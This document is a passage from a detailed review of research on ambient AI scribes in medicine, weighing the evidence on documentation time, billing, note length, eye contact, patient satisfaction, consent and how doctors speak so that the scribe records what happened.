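A simulation in Toronto found a far larger reduction in documentation time. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians as each saw four people acting as patients, two with a scribe and two without. Documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without the scribe and 11.2% with it, a reduction of 69.1%.

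The definition of documentation explains much of this. It covered typing, handwriting and pasting the draft into the record, but not reading the draft or scrolling. Scrolling went up from 10 seconds to 40, and physicians waited another 29 seconds for the scribe to produce the note. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, though this could be chance. Whole encounters took 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without, so a saving of 228 seconds on typing became 62 seconds overall. That difference was too small to be statistically significant with so few physicians, but it is close to the minute or so per visit that researchers have found in real clinics.

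The set-up favoured the scribe in other ways. Physicians had to use it when the protocol called for it, whereas those at UCLA used it in about a third of visits. Each physician saw a simple case without the scribe and then one with it, followed by two complex cases in the same order, so practice with the lab and its software could have improved the results with the scribe. All the patients were new, with almost empty charts. When doctors know a patient, they fill much of the note from templates and earlier notes, so a scribe has less typing to save. An error in a note about an actor harms nobody, which may have made the physicians quicker to accept the draft.

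### What clinicians think they save

Doctors estimate that scribes save much more time than the logs show. *CFPC's Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors*, from the Canadian college of family physicians, cites a 2026 survey in which physicians reported saving 64 minutes a day. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in one medical group, where most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic. The logs showed a drop of 13.6 minutes a day in time spent on notes, among frequent users only.

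Researchers at UCSF compared each physician's opinion of the scribe with that physician's log. Although 86.5% said that the scribe reduced their documentation time, those who reported larger reductions had not reliably saved more. In the researchers' statistical model, a physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. The chance was only 43% even for a physician who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

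The physicians may overestimate how much time they save because the work feels easier. Someone who no longer has to reconstruct six conversations at 5 p.m. could reasonably feel that the work has shrunk. Much of the time that doctors say they have saved may not exist, which matters to a hospital manager who wants to fill it with more patients.

Savings estimated from logs can also be too high when there is no comparison group. Documentation time at UCSF fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour after physicians got the scribe. That is a drop of 39 minutes over eight scheduled hours, more than twice the five-centre estimate, which included UCSF. UCSF may have done better than the other centres, but some of the drop might have happened without the scribe.

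### Newer scribes, similar savings

Scribes change quickly, so the age of the evidence matters. The newest data in these studies are from March 2026.

| Study | Scribe | Period | Saving on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Ambience, DAX Copilot, Abridge | June 2023 – August 2025 | 16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours |
| Pearlman and colleagues | Abridge | July – September 2024 | 1.8 minutes per appointment |
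| Lukac and colleagues | DAX Copilot, Nabla | November 2024 – January 2025 | Nabla 9.5%; DAX 1.7%, not significant |
| Beth Israel Lahey, in Europa Press | Not named | July 2024 – January 2026 | 1.2 minutes per visit |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | DAX Copilot | February 2025 – March 2026 | 72.6 seconds per encounter, on shift |

The later studies don't show the larger savings we would expect if better language models were steadily cutting the time clinicians spend on notes. But the studies differ too much in setting and method for a fair test of progress, and the Beth Israel Lahey figure averages over a year and a half, which could hide an improvement towards the end. A more accurate draft needs less editing, but the clinician still has to read it, so a better model alone can't cut the time below what reading takes.

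The meta-analysis also covers a narrow range of products. Most of its studies are of Abridge or DAX Copilot, so a hospital that buys a different scribe is relying on evidence about competing products.

### More visits

Adopters at the five centres delivered 0.49 more visits a week than they otherwise would have (0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%. This difference reflects a smaller decline among adopters, since raw average visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters.

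Clinicians who saved more time did not always add more visits. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but their number of visits hardly changed. Medical specialists saved less than half as much time and added 0.67 visits a week. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes and added 1.9 visits.

Clinicians who save a minute after each of 16 appointments will find it hard to fit in a seventeenth, because the time comes in pieces and the schedule is already fixed. They might also use the time to run less late. None of the five centres required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so the study shows what happens without that requirement. The Chicago study found no change in visits or appointment length, and the Beth Israel Lahey study found no gain in productivity. In Singapore, Tan and Heng timed consultations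 directly for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) and found less documentation but no significant change in total time per patient.

### Higher billing codes

A scribe could also raise income without adding a visit. Where the billing level depends on the complexity of a doctor's decisions, a fuller note can raise that level by recording a medication change or a second problem that a hurried doctor would have left out. The doctor may be charging for work that used to go unrecorded, or the note may make an ordinary visit look complicated. Counting billing codes can't show which is happening. Doctors who bill by time have the opposite incentive, because quicker notes leave them fewer minutes to bill.

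Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that adoption brought in $167 more per clinician per month (interval $87 to $248). They think this came from extra visits, a shift towards level 4 and level 5 codes, or both, and cite earlier single-centre evidence for the shift. A rough calculation suggests that the extra visits alone could explain the increase. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so each would need to bring in about $79, which is close to what Medicare pays for a routine follow-up. The intervals are wide enough that coding may also have changed somewhat.

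A programme in Massachusetts, in which AI drafted the notes and a remote human scribe finished them, had a bigger effect on billing. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that by day 50 clinicians' output had risen by 12.1%, measured in work relative value units. American insurers use these units to weigh how much physician work a service involves. They go up when a doctor sees more patients and also when the same patients get higher billing codes, so the 12.1% could reflect either. Only 66 of the 181 eligible clinicians joined, and they already had larger patient lists than the rest.

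Neither study tracked what insurers paid. The $167 is calculated by pricing every claim at Medicare's standard rate, so it doesn't account for claims that insurers refused or paid at a lower level. If scribes do lead to higher billing codes, insurers have a reason to ask for more evidence in the note, which would bring back the pressure that made notes long.

### Longer notes

The prediction that scribes would lengthen notes mostly holds in clinics. The earlier finding was about 259 extra characters per progress note. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reports a quality improvement study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on documentation and produced longer notes.

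The Stanford emergency department is an exception. Notes written with the scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment, or about 6%. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that the scribe may have replaced templated text or led physicians to cut padding. They did not assess quality, so the shorter notes could also have lost useful detail. If the scribe did replace templated text, then scribes lengthen notes that doctors used to type briefly and shorten notes that templates used to fill, and the prediction that notes will grow holds only in some clinics.

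The longer notes seen so far add little reading time for any one reader. An extra 259 characters is about 45 words, which takes around ten seconds to read, while the scribe saves the writer around a minute. The trade-off worsens if many people read the note, or if every visit adds another 45 words to a chart that someone later has to search.

### Evenings

Across the five centres, after-hours work fell by an estimated 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, but the fall was not statistically significant (the interval ran from 6.8 minutes less to half a minute more). The lack of significance is not a firm finding, because the fall was significant in each of three other analyses: one that left out Mass General Brigham, which supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 non-adopters, one that left out Davis instead, and one that used a different statistical method.

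Any benefit seems to go mainly to particular groups. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did 19.7 minutes less after-hours work, and women did 6.2 minutes less. Attending physicians saw no change. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with after-hours work falling by up to 16.6% and nurse practitioners and physician assistants getting back two and a half times as much time a day as physicians.

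Claims of larger savings come from weaker designs or from programmes that added people. In Ontario, 152 family doctors and nurse practitioners tried scribes for three months as part of the same project as the Toronto simulation. They spent three fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, according to Onil Bhattacharyya of Women's College Hospital, a partner in the study, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024). In the Massachusetts programme with human scribes, after-hours work rose by 32.1% at day 10 and then fell to 41.7% below its starting level by day 50, so a two-week study would have found an increase. By contrast, the Chicago and Beth Israel Lahey studies found no reduction in after-hours documentation.

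Some doctors may have used the saved time during the day to eat lunch or think between patients. EHR logs record neither, so unchanged evening EHR work doesn't mean that the saved time was wasted.

### Who gained from human scribes

Hospitals faced the question of how to use saved time when they hired people to type for doctors. Human scribes saved more time than AI has in most clinics. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review citing Hess and colleagues, reports that a scribe programme cut documentation time by 36% at two academic emergency departments with a combined 100,000 visits a year. Preiksaitis and colleagues note that, according to systematic reviews, human scribes in emergency departments also move patients through faster and raise productivity.

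Human scribes are paid wages, so a hospital has a reason to place them where extra visits will cover the cost. Before UCSF bought an AI scribe, it gave human scribes to about 15% of the physicians in its clinics, selecting ones with many patients. Under that arrangement, the hospital takes part of the gain as income, and the doctor types less but still sees a full list of patients.

AI scribes weaken this pressure because they cost less. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Mitchell, 2026) puts commercial products at $99 and up, presumably per clinician per month. At $99, the $167 in extra monthly revenue would cover the licence without a change to the schedule, though not necessarily training and support. If the licence cost more than $167, a finance department might ask for another patient or two a week.

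Doctors might accept seeing more patients if they had really gained the time. The UCSF researchers warn that the physicians who feel they have saved time are often not the ones with savings in their logs, so asking everyone with a scribe to see more patients could cancel the improvement in well-being. A hospital that wants more visits would do better to look first at the slow documenters, who do have logged savings, and to check whether those savings fall during clinic hours, when patients could come in.

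## Eye contact and the patient's sense of being heard

A scribe that saves only a minute per visit may still be worth having if the doctor spends more of the visit looking at the patient. Wachter's case for scribes rests largely on this benefit, and many clinicians in the English pilot said their eye contact had improved. But doctors have proved unreliable at judging how much time scribes save, and they may be no better at judging their own eye contact. Researchers can check these impressions with stopwatches, cameras and patients' ratings.

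### Where doctors and patients look

People usually take a listener's gaze as a sign of attention, so a doctor who turns to the monitor can seem to have stopped listening even when she is typing what the patient just said. The patient can't tell whether she is recording his pain, looking up an old scan or reading a message about somebody else. He may wait in silence until she looks back, or cut his story short, and she may miss a wince while her eyes are on the screen.

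Northwestern University's *Do Doctors Spend Too Much Time Looking at Computer Screen?* describes a study in which Enid Montague and Onur Asan filmed 100 visits. The doctors spent about a third of each visit looking at the screen. According to Montague, the patients almost always looked at it too, whether or not they could see or understand what was on it. She thinks this much screen time probably makes doctors worse at listening and solving problems, but the cameras recorded only where people looked and how they behaved, so the recordings alone can't confirm it.

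Montague later worked on *Evaluation of Eye Gaze Dynamics During Physician-Patient-Computer Interaction* (2023), which used film of 77 visits with 11 doctors at three Chicago clinics for people with low incomes or no insurance. Outside physical examinations, the doctors looked at their laptops 40.5% of the time and at the patient 39.5%, while the patients looked at the laptops only 1.7% of the time. After a doctor turned to the laptop, the patient looked at it next in 84 of 1,900 cases, or about 4%, compared with about 1% after the doctor turned to the patient. So the doctor's gaze seems to draw the patient's, but much less strongly than the Northwestern study suggests. A laptop that faces the doctor gives the patient little to look at, which may explain some of the difference.

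### Typing and looking are different problems

Street and colleagues (2018), in *Keystrokes, Mouse Clicks, and Gazing at the Computer*, measured physicians' typing separately from their looking at the computer. They recorded 217 patients' consultations with 32 physicians and counted how often patients asked questions, stated preferences or expressed concerns. Patients did these things less often when the physician typed more, and there was more silence when the physician looked at the computer more. The researchers suggest that patients hold back more when a physician is visibly busy typing than when she is only looking at the record.

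If that is right, a scribe removes the more harmful of the two habits. But the study compared different consultations at one point in time, so the causation could run the other way, with doctors typing more because quiet patients leave them time to do so.

For *EHR use and patient satisfaction* (*The Journal of Family Practice*, 2015), researchers recorded the room and the computer screen during 126 consultations with 23 clinicians at four veterans' clinics in San Diego, then gave the patients a questionnaire. Patients were more satisfied when the clinician had looked at them for longer. Longer visits allow more eye contact, so the researchers also calculated the percentage of each visit that the clinician spent looking at the patient. A higher percentage still predicted better ratings of how patient-centred the communication was. Again, doctors may simply look more at the patients they get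 on with, who would have given them good ratings anyway.

### Why satisfaction often held up

Patients' ratings often didn't fall as EHRs spread, which suggests that screens didn't badly harm consultations. The San Diego patients were highly satisfied overall, even though their clinicians used the computer heavily. The San Diego researchers also cite a survey of about 300 patients at a family medicine clinic, 75% of whom thought EHRs had improved their care. In a hospital survey, inpatients reported more communication with resident doctors after an EHR arrived. Yet in an outpatient study, physicians looked at their patients less after switching from paper, so satisfaction evidently doesn't have to fall when eye contact does.

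Skill is one likely reason. Street and colleagues found that patients participated more actively when physicians invited their views and offered support. Physicians' computer use did not predict how much they invited views or offered support. A doctor can ask "What worries you most about it?" with her hands on the keyboard. The Chicago paper cites a study in which patients watched videos of doctors using the record, and most preferred the doctors who talked and looked at the patient while typing.

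The position of the screen may matter too. According to Northwestern University, Montague suggests that future systems could make it easier for doctors and patients to share the screen. If a doctor turns the monitor to show a patient how his blood pressure has fallen, the patient probably doesn't feel ignored, but an observer timing gaze would count that minute as screen gaze, just like a minute of silent typing. Eye contact also isn't always welcome. In another study that the Chicago paper cites, a physician's prolonged gaze made people with social anxiety uncomfortable and reduced their trust.

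### Nine clinicians in Singapore

If typing draws doctors' eyes to the screen, a scribe should let them look at the patient more. The gain should be larger for doctors who type more during the visit, but they will all still have to use the screen to check results and enter orders.

Researchers at Singapore General Hospital tested this by putting observers in the consulting room. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the observers timed 169 consultations with nine clinicians from seven specialties. The clinicians used a scribe the hospital had built in 78 of the consultations and typed as usual in the other 91.

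Clinicians looked directly at the patient for 69.6% of the consultation without the scribe and 77.1% with it. After Tan and Heng adjusted for differences between clinicians and between new and returning patients, the gain was 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.0). Eight of the nine clinicians made more eye contact, with increases of 4% to 36% relative to their starting levels.

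Visit length did not change significantly, averaging 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it. Multiplying these averages by the eye-contact percentages gives rough estimates of the time the clinician spent looking away, about three and a half minutes without the scribe and two and a half with it. Time spent looking at the patient changed less, rising from about 8.0 minutes to 8.4, because visits with the scribe were slightly shorter, perhaps by chance. Tan and Heng conclude that scribes shift clinicians' effort towards the patient, not towards seeing more patients. The figures fit that conclusion, but the shift is small enough that some patients might not notice.

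These clinicians were also likely to show the scribe at its best. All of them had written at least 30 notes with it in the previous three months, and they had practised for an average of 21 years. The researchers chose them from 27 eligible users based on scheduling. Each clinician picked one clinic session with the scribe and a similar one without it, and the order was not random. Both the observers and the clinicians knew when the scribe was on, and a doctor who knows her gaze is being timed may deliberately look up more. Each clinician had the same observer in both sessions, which makes the comparison fairer, but no second observer checked the timings.

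The study's rules may also have exaggerated the gain, because clinicians had to finish each note during the consultation or immediately afterwards. Anyone who normally leaves notes until the evening would have typed more than usual in front of patients in the session without the scribe. Eye contact probably did rise, since almost every clinician changed in the same direction and the explanation is simple, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

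### Doctors who barely typed

*Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) is a Dutch study of a scribe that had little typing to remove. It followed 12 general practitioners, some still in training, for two days without the scribe and two days with it. Across 535 consultations, the scribe cut documentation time by 43 seconds per consultation. Patients' questionnaire answers did not change on any of five scales, which included communication, their relationship with the staff and how they felt afterwards.

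Almost all the doctors said they had barely typed during consultations before using the scribe, so they saw no difference in how they interacted with patients. A few used to type while the patient undressed for an examination, and with the scribe they spent that time waiting.

The researchers also interviewed 48 patients. Most had noticed no difference and said their doctor had always given them enough attention. Some felt they got more attention, and a few of them had noticed more eye contact, which they said made it easier to get to the heart of the problem.

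This fits the prediction, as does the English pilot, in which general practitioners who quickly wrote short notes saw little advantage in switching. But van Linschoten and colleagues did not time anyone's gaze, so the explanation depends on the doctors' own account of how little they typed. With only 12 doctors, the study could also have missed a small improvement.

### Asking patients directly

Some of the most enthusiastic accounts come from small studies in which everyone knew what the scribe was for. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, psychiatrists tried a scribe with people playing patients. One psychiatrist said it let them "forget paper, forget computer, forget everything". Psychiatrists may benefit more than most clinicians because so much of their work is watching and listening.

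In Singapore, 27 of 39 patients said that the doctor had focused on them more. Of the 18 whose consultations were also timed, 11 said this, and their doctors made more eye contact than they did in visits without the scribe (72.7% compared with 63.1%, a difference that could be due to chance). Tan and Heng take this agreement as support for both measures.

The hospital's survey is weak support. It included only patients whose doctor had used the scribe, so nobody knows how many other patients would have said the same. Surveyors asked the questions aloud in the clinic straight after the visit, when patients may be reluctant to criticise. Doctors could also exclude patients they considered unsuitable, such as someone who had just received a poor prognosis. About half the patients surveyed were neutral on whether the scribe had improved their visit.

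Routine satisfaction surveys avoid some of these problems. Hospitals send them after all kinds of visits, and the questions don't mention scribes, so researchers can compare the answers of patients seen with and without a scribe.

### Listening scores in 14 emergency departments

The clearest improvement was at 14 emergency departments run by Inova, a health system in Virginia. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) linked patients' survey answers to notes written between May 2024 and June 2025. When the clinician had used an AI scribe, 82.0% of patients gave the highest of five scores for whether doctors "took the time to listen", compared with 76.6% when the clinician had not.

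Patients were not significantly more likely to give the top score for recommending the clinician (77.6% compared with 75.0%). The interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points lower to 6.3 points higher, which includes a gain as large as the one for listening. The data are therefore too imprecise to conclude that scribes make doctors seem more attentive without changing what patients think of them overall.

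Better doctors might be more likely to use scribes, so the researchers also compared visits with and without a scribe for the same clinicians. The gap in listening scores barely changed. But clinicians used the scribe for only 8.6% of notes, and they chose which ones. Kashiouris and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoided it when the conversation was fragmented or interrupted, or when the patient was intoxicated. Those patients would probably be less likely to feel heard however the clinician took notes. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, urgency, how they arrived and where they went afterwards, but none of these measures how well the conversation went.

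They also found that each extra minute of recorded conversation raised the odds of a top listening score by 5%, and they treat this as some support for an effect of the scribe. A simpler explanation is that patients feel heard when a doctor talks to them for longer, with or without a scribe. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe, but this study did not measure gaze either, so it does not show whether they used the freed attention to look at the patient.

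### Scores that have little room to rise

*Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared patient satisfaction scores before and after 49 clinicians at the University of Rochester began using DAX. The survey company converts five possible answers, from "very poor" to "very good", to a scale from 0 to 100. The score for how much concern clinicians showed for patients' worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2. The overall rating rose from 93.7 to 95.0 and the likelihood of recommending the clinician from 94.0 to 94.9, but both increases could be due to chance.

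Scores like these have a ceiling effect. Many patients already choose the best answer, so they can't report that the second visit was better than the first, and the average can rise only a little. On this scale "good" is worth 75 points and "very good" 100. If every patient chose one of those two, an average of 94.3 would mean that 77% had answered "very good", and 96.2 would mean that 85% had. A gain of only 1.9 points could therefore mean that eight patients in every hundred moved up to the top answer, a slightly larger shift than in the emergency departments.

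The Rochester study had no comparison group, so the scores of clinicians without DAX might have risen just as much. Davis and colleagues also couldn't link a score to a particular visit, and clinicians used DAX for only 52% of encounters on average, so the "after" scores include many patients whose clinician didn't use it that day.

Clinicians who used DAX for up to half of their encounters gained 3.2 points on concern, from 91.9 to 95.1, while heavier users gained 1.8, from 95.0 to 96.8. If DAX caused the improvement, heavier users would probably have gained at least as much. Davis and colleagues suggest that lighter users may have saved it for visits that needed detailed or emotional conversation. The lighter users also had more room to improve, and unusually low scores tend to rise on their own. With so few clinicians, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

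### Six questions at Emory

A much larger survey found almost no effect. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, analysed answers from 8,120 patients who visited Emory's outpatient clinics between February and April 2025. The survey covered the clinician's communication and attention, how much time the clinician seemed to spend, the overall interaction, the patient's understanding of health information and the written visit summary.

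Patients' answers differed only on the time question. Those whose clinician used a scribe had 13% higher odds of giving a more satisfied answer (interval 1% to 26%). If 75% of patients would otherwise have given the top answer, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 77%.

Even this result may be due to chance. If scribes had no effect and the six answers were independent, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would look statistically significant. The answers are surely related, which lowers that chance somewhat, but a standard correction for six questions requires a P value below about 0.008, and this one was 0.033. Patel and colleagues found no detectable difference in ratings of the clinician's attention, the question closest to eye contact.

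The pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also left satisfaction unchanged. Frequent users' scores for "provider listened to me" rose, but not significantly. Together, the routine surveys suggest that scribes make at most a small difference to how patients rate an ordinary visit. The surveys also show no sign that scribes lower those ratings, which may matter more to some hospitals.

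### Who answers, and what they expect

Most patients' opinions are missing from these studies. The emergency department study covered about 259,000 encounters, but its listening result comes from 8,872 surveys, about 3% of that number. Such surveys commonly leave out admitted patients, so the result applies mainly to people well enough to go home. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research that found non-response bias in the Press Ganey survey, which both Inova and Rochester use.

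A low survey response rate distorts the comparison between visits with and without a scribe if the scribe, or the choice to use it, affects who replies. For example, a talkative patient with a clear story may be easier to record, more pleased with the visit and more willing to fill in a form. If annoyed patients ignore the survey equally often after both kinds of visit, the scores are too high in both groups, but this doesn't by itself create a difference between them.

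Asking for consent might also influence patients' answers. A doctor who explains that the microphone will let her look at the patient instead of the screen has told the patient what to notice. Some of the Dutch doctors usually skipped the explanation to save time, and most of their patients didn't notice the microphone. That could be another reason their patients' ratings stayed the same.

### Results that have not appeared

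A randomised comparison would deal with much of this, and the UCLA trial offers one. *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025) is the plan for comparing survey answers from the participating physicians' patients. The main measure is a score from 0 to 100 based on four questions about whether the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time. The researchers will compare physicians by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the scribe, and will adjust for each physician's earlier scores. They fixed the plan after the trial had ended but before they looked at the survey data.

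The registry entry, UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), lists the study as completed. It contained no results when UCLA last edited it in February 2026, and no publication seems to have followed.

When the results appear, a finding of no difference will be hard to interpret. The 36,235 eligible visits produced only 749 surveys, or about three per physician. Physicians in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, the original trial, used their scribes in only about a third of visits. If a scribe raised the share of top listening scores by 5.4 points in the visits where it was used, as in the emergency departments, the average gain across all visits would be less than two points. If the surveys were split between the groups in the same proportions as the physicians, the margin of error on such a share would be about six points either way. The planned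 average score is more sensitive than a count of top scores, but probably not sensitive enough to detect so small a gain.

UCLA plans to look separately at the third of physicians with the lowest communication scores before the trial. Their patients have the most room to report an improvement, though there will be even fewer surveys to analyze. *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI documentation, recommends that hospitals use the same communication questions, partly because many already collect the answers. A hospital that does so will need far more surveys than UCLA had.

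*Ambient Digital Scribes Populating Clinical Notes*, a Duke University trial registration, describes audio recordings of clinicians' conversations with patients before and after the clinicians received one of two scribes. The trial enrolled 261 patients. The researchers planned to count how often patients asked questions and how often clinicians reflected back what a patient had said. They also planned to record whether clinicians responded with empathy when a patient gave them an opening, for example by mentioning a fear.

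That comes closer to measuring what a doctor notices than eye contact or a satisfaction score does. The registry lists the Duke study as completed, but its results don't seem to have appeared either. The study has no separate group of clinicians without scribes, so any change could have other causes. Sound recordings also can't show whether the doctors who responded more were the ones who looked up.

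## Talking, thinking and remembering when nobody types

A doctor who types a note can include what she saw, felt by touch and already knew about the patient. An ambient scribe works mainly from sound, so a doctor who stops typing has to say those things aloud or add them later. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied how 17 family physicians in and around Toronto dealt with this.

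The researchers shadowed five of the physicians in clinic for up to four hours each. The other 12 demonstrated a typical visit on a shared screen. All 17 then gave interviews, which supplied most of the findings. The physicians used six different products, and 12 of the 17 had been using a scribe for less than six months. Fourteen were satisfied with theirs, so the study mostly misses doctors who tried a scribe and gave up. The researchers did not interview patients. They collected the data in late 2024 and expect better models to reduce transcription errors but not the problems caused by recording only sound.

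### Two listeners

Many of the physicians had begun speaking with both the patient and the scribe in mind. A doctor who used to bend a patient's knee in silence now described what she was doing and what she found. Some also summed up the visit at the end so that the scribe would record the plan clearly, which gave the patient a summary too. Ten of the 17 thought talking this way helped patients understand their care. Eleven said they could let patients jump between a headache, a low mood and a sore back, because the scribe would sort the note by problem.

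Doctors often need plain words for the patient and clinical terms for the note, and some scribes can translate between them. In the Dubai simulation described in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a psychiatrist asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the draft said the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased, but the clinical phrase can suggest a more formal assessment than the doctor carried out.

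Normal findings are harder to say aloud. A good note records that a sore joint is not swollen or hot, because that helps rule out an infection, but a patient may find it odd to hear a list of things that aren't wrong. A physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (Shah, Crowell and colleagues, 2025) called speaking the examination aloud "a little bit awkward". In Dubai, one psychiatrist told an actor playing a patient, "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the scribe would include it. With a real patient, that remark could change the behavior the psychiatrist was trying to observe, by stopping the fidgeting or making the patient more anxious.

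Doctors also keep some thoughts to themselves for good reason. One Toronto physician told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and after the visit added to the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. So even with a scribe, doctors write some of the most important sentences themselves, from memory.

### From "it hurts here" to the note

Fourteen of the 17 physicians said their scribes left out things that doctor and patient had understood without words. Pointing is the simplest case. Suppose a woman mentions an operation on her right knee ten years ago, then touches the inner side of her left knee and says, "It hurts here when I go downstairs." A doctor who was typing would look up and write "left medial knee pain, worse on stairs".

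With a scribe, the sentence goes through the stages that Kuhn describes. The speech recognition software gets every word right, and the next program correctly labels the speaker as the patient. But the transcript doesn't say which knee hurts, because the patient never said. The language model might write "pain when descending stairs", which leaves out the location, and the doctor can see that it's missing. Or it might attribute the pain to the only knee that anyone named and write "right knee pain", which looks complete but is wrong.

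If the doctor reads the draft as soon as the patient leaves, she will probably remember which knee the patient touched and correct the draft, but she may not if she reads it at six o'clock, after 20 more patients. Playing back the recording won't help, because the audio doesn't show which knee the patient touched.

One Toronto physician avoids the problem by replying, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee." The draft then includes the location, and the patient can say if the pain is a little lower. Another physician asks patients to say where "here" is. Both methods take only a few seconds, though the first physician suspects that patients find the running commentary slightly mad.

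Shared history is easier to miss than a gesture, because neither person has a reason to mention it. One physician talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew the patient had metastatic cancer, but the draft left out the cancer. Scribes that also draw on the patient's chart may fix this. In Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*, a Stanford physician describes one that sometimes reminds him of things he might have forgotten.

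Scribes also include too much. Ten physicians described stray remarks that ended up in the note. One man said his wife's leg hurt too, and the scribe added her pain to his record. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it as the main diagnosis. A doctor typing the note would have left both out without thinking.

### Asking permission

Fifteen of the 17 physicians said that explaining the scribe and asking for consent took up part of the visit. One, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, estimated that this took two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit with a new patient. Even the low end of that estimate is more than the minute or so that scribes typically save on a note, though patients who have agreed before should need less explanation. The studies of documentation time don't count these minutes, which come out of the conversation rather than the time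 spent on the note.

The same physician could not confidently answer patients' questions about who could see the recordings, which was most uncomfortable when the visit concerned sexual or mental health. Huang and colleagues suggest that clinics explain the scribe electronically before the appointment. That would save time during the visit, although a patient who agrees in advance may not yet know that he will want to talk about his drinking.

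Seven physicians suspected that some patients held back because of the scribe. One patient agreed to it and later asked the doctor to turn it off. Another refused to have a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought this man didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him, but the man may just not have believed the promise.

Some physicians avoid the question by not mentioning the scribe when they expect a difficult conversation. This spares a distressed patient one more decision. It also keeps the patients most likely to object out of the recorded visits, so studies of those visits will tend to overstate patients' comfort with scribes.

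### What patients say about being recorded

Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. Of the 54 who answered the questions about attitudes, 16 (30%) said they would be less open about their concerns if an AI was listening, and 24 (44%) disagreed. Twelve preferred that doctors not use the AI, and 24 wanted doctors to ask for consent every time they used it.

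These patients were predicting their own behaviour, and only six said they understood the technology very well. A patient who expects to hold back may soon forget the microphone and speak freely. But people usually have little to hide about a broken wrist, so the share who would hold back could be higher in a psychiatric or sexual health clinic.

Patients who have had a visit with an AI scribe seem fairly positive about it. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,202 answers to a survey that Stanford emailed to patients after such visits. About 74% wanted the clinician to use the scribe again, 19% did not, and the rest gave no answer. About 70% found it helpful. Three in five respondents were aged 70 or over, which is reassuring because the over-60s in the fracture clinic were the most likely to prefer no AI.

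But the survey excluded patients who had refused the scribe, and its response rate is unknown. It also had no questions about privacy or trust, or about why 416 people wouldn't want the scribe again. All 416 had been free to decline it, so a patient who allows the recording may still dislike it.

Patients can also change their minds about the scribe. A physician in the earlier Stanford interviews described two patients who agreed to it, felt uncomfortable when they later read their notes, and sent messages asking the physician never to use it again. It is unclear what upset them, though they may have found remarks in the record that they had thought of as small talk. The story is second-hand and involves only two people, but a survey sent soon after the visit could easily miss objections like theirs.

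There is even less evidence for clinicians' accounts of what patients gain. One Toronto physician said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard, and another thought that patients "probably appreciate" a spoken examination. Both may be right, but nobody asked the patients. Actors playing patients in the Dubai simulation agreed with the psychiatrists that the conversation improved. One, playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, said that psychiatrists using the scribe noticed sooner when the actor picked at a dress. But the visits with the scribe always came second, when the psychiatrists had already practised, and a healthy actor can't report what an ill patient would feel. The actor who played a patient with schizophrenia thought that such a patient might refuse to be recorded. A real patient told KFF Health News that the scribe had not changed her experience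 much, which fits the small differences in most routine satisfaction surveys.

No study seems to have measured whether patients disclose less when a scribe is on. A researcher could test this by switching the scribe on for randomly chosen visits and comparing how often patients mention alcohol, sex or suicidal thoughts with it on and off. Until then, the 30% from patients at the fracture clinic and the Toronto physicians' suspicion about patients are both guesses.

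### Writing as a way of thinking

Voigt (2026), in an essay for the medical honour society Alpha Omega Alpha, argues that we can't assume writing a note is separable from the thinking it records. People who argue for scribes make that assumption when they treat the note as a record of thinking the doctor has already done. To write a note, a doctor has to choose what mattered, put it in order and commit to an explanation. The standard SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan) encourages this. Lawrence Weed developed it to get physicians to show their reasoning on the page, according to The Medical Republic's *Does using AI change how doctors think?*

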